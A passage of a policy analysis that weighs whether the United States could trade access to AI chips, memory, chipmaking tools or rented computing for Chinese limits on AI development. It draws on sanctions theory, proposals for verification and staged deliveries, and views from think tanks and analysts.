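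| Frontier chips, such as Blackwell | High for companies; uncertain for the government | Poor | As for the H20 | High |
| High-bandwidth memory | High | Good; it goes into Chinese chips | Easy for new sales, but Huawei can stockpile | High |
| Chipmaking tools | Very high, but over several years | Very good | Hard, although the machines need foreign parts and servicing | Very high and long-lasting |
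| Rented computing | Moderate to high | Mixed; it leaves Huawei the mainland market but keeps programmers on CUDA | Very easy | Low to moderate, if the operator monitors its use |

Washington has already given away most of the bargaining value of the H200. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, objected in December 2025 that the sales would give Chinese companies better chips at once and set a bad precedent for later talks. Beijing has since turned most of the chips away, so Chinese companies have gained less than FDD feared. The precedent still matters, because Beijing has little reason to offer concessions for something that Washington once approved without publicly asking for anything in return.

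A frontier chip would be a bigger offer. Trump hinted in August 2025 that he might approve a scaled-back Blackwell chip for China, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2025). Nvidia designed such a chip, the B30A, but Washington had not agreed to release it by May 2026, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. A better chip might not tempt Beijing more, because it would help Chinese AI companies more but also be harder for Huawei to compete with. Both the benefit and the harm in the model would rise.

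High-bandwidth memory avoids that conflict. An H200 holds about as much of it as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does twice as much arithmetic. If Washington offered China a choice between 250,000 H200s and enough memory for 250,000 950DTs, the memory would give China only half as much computing power. But Huawei could sell the finished chips for about $9 billion at September 2026 prices, three-quarters of what it expects to earn from AI processors that year. The chips' users would also write programs for Huawei's software. An insider told the Financial Times that easing the memory controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025).

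Chipmaking tools would be worth more to Beijing, because they would let China make its own memory and processors for years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Washington could not deliver those machines alone, since ASML makes them and the Dutch government would have to agree. Washington would also lose leverage, because Beijing would have less use for anything else on the list once Chinese factories could make good memory and processors in volume.

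Renting out computing power may offer Washington the best terms. An operator can cut off a tenant within minutes and check whether the tenant is training a model larger than an agreement allows. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* recommends renting out chips in American data centres instead of exporting them, and keeping the chips there would make both tasks easier. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures over Washington's November rule and asked for talks, so it evidently cares about rented chips. But governments also threaten retaliation to discourage further restrictions, so Beijing might concede less than its reaction suggests. It would probably also resist any arrangement that let American operators monitor its leading laboratories.

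The security risk of relaxing controls depends heavily on how fast AI is advancing. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that critics of chip sales were assuming that AI far beyond human ability was close. It said progress had levelled off, in which case strict controls would mostly deprive American companies of Chinese customers. AI models have improved rapidly since then, so the same reasoning now supports caution about selling the more powerful items.

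### Proposals that trade chips for AI limits

Some proposals for governing AI internationally would give states access to chips in return for accepting rules. They borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections can get help with civilian nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would reserve the best AI chips for states that comply with international safeguards. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would develop the safeguards, monitor large training projects and help members benefit from AI.

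*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a similar club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

These proposals assume that a government outside the club wants the chips and cannot replace them. That is plausible for most countries, which make no AI accelerators and have no domestic chip designer to protect. It is less plausible for China, which is developing its own chips much as it developed its own nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the prospect of foreign reactors did not persuade it to disarm. It joined the non-proliferation treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

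Domino Theory reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to think about relaxing its chip controls if Beijing will sign an agreement on AI safety. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they have not stopped China from building powerful AI, so Washington should be willing to compromise on them. But if the controls have done China little harm, removing them may not be worth much to Beijing. His proposal works best in the narrow case where the controls hurt China in ways that matter to its government but do little for American security.

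McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Washington should do the opposite. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, describes the 2024 US-China AI talks in Geneva as a warning. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology.

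McGuire estimates that American AI was eight months ahead of China's in spring 2026 and that much tighter controls could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. He expects that China, if it were that far behind, would accept limits on AI because they would also restrain the United States. Beijing would get American restraint in return, without any extra chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that publicly attributing China's AI progress to theft and loopholes would make technical talks on safety harder.

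Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which also describes the mismatch in Geneva, instead advises leaving export controls out of the AI talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", as quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). His view matters to Beijing even while his party is out of power, because a future administration might share it and cancel a deal.

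Two other studies describe agreements in which China would get something other than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China, which has far fewer AI chips, threatens war because it fears the system will design much more powerful AI systems. The two governments agree to slow AI development, and inspectors mostly monitor the United States. China might also get access to the previous generation of American AI models or a share of the economic gains.

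*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips and tracks new ones. Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to pressure non-members. Inspectors would have physical access to chips at first, and would check whether operators were training new models or running existing ones.

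That draft also shows how a limit on AI can reduce the value of the chips offered in exchange for it. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a total that a thousand H200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could reach in about a month. If China obeyed the limit, it could use hundreds of thousands of H200s for inference or small training runs, but not to train one large model. Nvidia's advantage is greatest in large training runs, and Beijing would rather use Chinese chips for inference. A looser agreement, such as one that required safety tests but set no ceiling on training, would leave the chips more useful.

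An agreement could also make chip sales safer for the United States by letting inspectors confirm that Chinese laboratories were using their H200s only for permitted work. But the inspections would probably depend on the kind of location-reporting chips that Beijing has said it distrusts.

### Promises that Washington can take back

The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that an offer is a reward only if it improves on what the recipient already expects. A worker who expects a $200 bonus will not feel rewarded by one of $100. The value of a US offer to Beijing therefore depends more on what Beijing expects from Washington next year than on what it could buy last year. With Congress moving to ban Blackwell sales, a promise to license Blackwells would clearly exceed Beijing's expectations, but another batch of H200 licences would not.

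Washington can also lower those expectations before it makes an offer. Baldwin gives the example of someone who tips a boat so that an offer to stop tipping it will look like a reward. Washington could do the same with the November rule on rented computing, restricting the chips and then offering licences in return for concessions. But the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If Beijing believes that, it will regard the licences as something Washington already owes it. Baldwin also warns that punishment makes the target less willing to cooperate on other matters, which could include AI safety.

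Baldwin also points out that a promise has to be kept if it works, whereas a threat usually has to be carried out only if the target defies it. If China accepts limits on AI in return for chips, Washington has to strengthen a rival by delivering them, which it wouldn't have to do if a threat had persuaded China instead. An American president would then be under pressure to find a reason to stop deliveries, and Beijing can foresee this.

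Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, attributes the rarity of such deals between states partly to timing. One side usually has to deliver first, and no court can make the other keep its promise. North Korea agreed in 1994 to end its nuclear weapons programme, and it received fuel oil and investment in two civilian reactors years before it had to allow full inspections. By late 1998 there were signs that it would break the agreement. In a chip deal, China could import the chips and then turn inspectors away, or it could halt a large training project and then lose its chip licences.

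Rivals that expect more disputes also hesitate because each worries that a concession now will weaken its position later. Drezner argues that states therefore tend to try coercing an adversary first and offer inducements only when that fails.

Even an honest American offer might not convince Beijing. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), explains that governments often defy threats they believe because they expect the punishment to continue even if they comply. South Africa's leaders thought giving up nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other governments were also punishing the country for apartheid. Beijing could reason the same way. Washington has justified chip controls by pointing to China's military and its surveillance of its own people, and neither concern would disappear if China accepted limits on AI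 training.

Pauly finds that governments can reduce this problem by separating their demands and controlling anyone who might spoil the deal. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from sanctions over other issues and agreed to legislation that limited how Congress could intervene. For a chip agreement, Washington could similarly list the controls it would lift in return for AI limits, and Congress could write the exception into law. But the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Chinese negotiators would surely remember that.

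*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a stronger state makes more believable threats but less believable promises of restraint, unless it has a record of holding back when others comply. By this argument, the hold over advanced chips that lets Washington offer relaxed controls also gives Beijing more reason to doubt the offer. Washington's repeated changes of policy on the H20 do not establish such a record.

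A US promise to supply chips would also depend on Nvidia, because an export licence allows the company to sell but does not oblige it to. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026 while its American approvals were still in place, which raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement, according to AsiaOne. To make supply reliable, an agreement would need contracts with Nvidia and reserved capacity at TSMC, as well as a commitment from the US government.

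Exchanging chips and limits in stages would reduce the risk for both sides. Suppose Washington split the 200,000 chips in the invented example into four equal deliveries and released each one after inspectors confirmed that China was keeping the agreement. China's gain from each delivery would be:

| Delivery | Chips | China's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $875 million |
| 2 | 50,000 | $625 million |
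| 3 | 50,000 | $375 million |
| 4 | 50,000 | $125 million |

If either side cheated, the other would lose at most the value of one stage. But China would have three-quarters of the total gain after two deliveries, so the last one would give it little reason to keep complying. Washington could make the later deliveries larger, or promise a steady supply of newer chips as the old ones wore out. A steady supply would preserve the incentive for longer, but it would also prolong the dependence that Beijing is trying to end.

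Beijing would trust a large delivery of memory or chipmaking tools more than a yearly licence, because it could keep using them whatever Washington did next. But Washington would then have little left to withhold if China broke the agreement.

### Would Beijing still pay for access?

China is far behind in computing, which supports the view that chip access is still valuable. McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies. CNBC reported in November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones could together widen the gap between the countries' best models through 2027. Xiang, quoted by Tao, agreed that the gap "could persist for quite some time". Beijing welcomed Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, which shows that it can relax its restrictions when a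 shortage hurts. It might relax them much further if it came to see the AI gap as a greater danger than dependence on Nvidia.

Beijing can already ease its chip shortage without conceding anything, by admitting more of the H200s that Washington has licensed. Until it does, Washington cannot win concessions by offering more of them. Beijing might make concessions for what Washington still withholds. But if computing power becomes so important that Beijing would accept limits on its AI to get more, Washington will be more reluctant to sell it. A deal needs something whose value to Beijing outweighs the security risk to the United States. Monitored rental of computing power comes closest, although Beijing would have to accept the monitoring.

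The opposite view is that Washington has almost nothing left to offer. Beijing turned away most of the H200s when they came without political conditions, so it is unlikely to accept limits on AI to get them. Its alternatives are also improving. Ma Jihua, another Chinese telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that smuggling has undermined the controls, and that having the best chips no longer guarantees the fastest progress in AI.

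That case is convincing for the H200, which Huawei expects to match in arithmetic speed in 2027, but weaker for the rest of the list. Chinese companies would not be offering such high prices for Nvidia servers if better algorithms had made hardware unimportant, and a laboratory with good algorithms can do even more with extra chips. Beijing's refusals are also little evidence of how much it values access to memory, which its officials have asked for, or chipmaking tools, since both would help Huawei instead of competing with it.
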